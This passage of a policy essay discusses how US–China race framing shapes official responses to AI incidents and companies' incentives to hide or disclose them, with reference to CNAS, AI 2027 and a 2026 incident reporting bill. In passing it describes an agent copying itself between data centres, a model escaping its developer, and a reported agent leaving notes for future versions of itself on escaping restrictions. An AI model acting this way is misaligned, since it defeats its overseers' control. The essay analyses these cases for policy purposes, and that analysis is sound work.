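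Abiri also discusses AI 2027, a fictional scenario by a group of forecasters. In it, a foreign power gets hold of an American model, and both sides then speed up instead of adding safeguards. American officials consider arms control but prefer to extend their lead, and they draw up plans for strikes on foreign data centres. The scenario reflects how the forecasters expect officials to behave, so it can't confirm that they would behave that way.

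In the suspension of Claude Fable 5, worry about foreigners was a reason to act, and officials were willing to lose the use of the best American models for a while. If a model escaped from its own developer, the same worry might be a reason to hesitate.

An exercise could measure how competitive framing affects officials' response to an incident. Two groups of officials would face the same incident, such as an agent that keeps copying itself between data centres and that engineers can stop only by halting a company's training for four weeks. One group would read in its briefing that China was seven months behind and training at full speed, while the other would read nothing about China. If the group that knew about China ordered shorter halts or took longer to decide, the difference would show how much the race affected its judgement.

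### Reasons to keep an incident quiet

The argument that an accident would hand China the lead also gives people a reason to hide one. If the damage comes from public anger, an official who wants to protect the lead may prefer that the public never finds out. CNAS draws the opposite conclusion and asks for more reporting, but a company could stay silent and believe it was being patriotic.

Companies sometimes keep quiet about incidents. CNAS quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME after the Hugging Face attack that "related incidents have been happening for a while". It also cites a Reuters report that an agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than ones that stay within their own systems.

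None of these cases shows that anyone kept quiet because of China. Embarrassment, legal risk and competition with other American companies could each explain the silence. OpenAI was also slow to tell Australia, an American ally, about the Medicare breach, and fear of helping China is unlikely to be the reason. Competitive framing may simply give companies a respectable excuse to keep quiet when they already wanted to.

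The country's interest can differ from the company's. Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look for them. One company's disclosure can let its competitors fix a fault before it causes a bigger accident, which protects the national lead. But the company that discloses first is embarrassed, while its competitors get much of the benefit. So even a government that cared only about the race would have a reason to require disclosure.

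Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, about a month before OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require companies to disclose significant risks and incidents. CNAS also wants companies to report on their security practices and monitoring systems, but those details could also help a spy.

Confidential reports to the government would protect those details, and would probably be easier to defend in Washington than publication. But Chinese developers would then learn less about American failures and have less reason to check their own systems for the same faults. As a result, American companies could be the only ones that stop, even though the secrecy was meant to protect the American lead.
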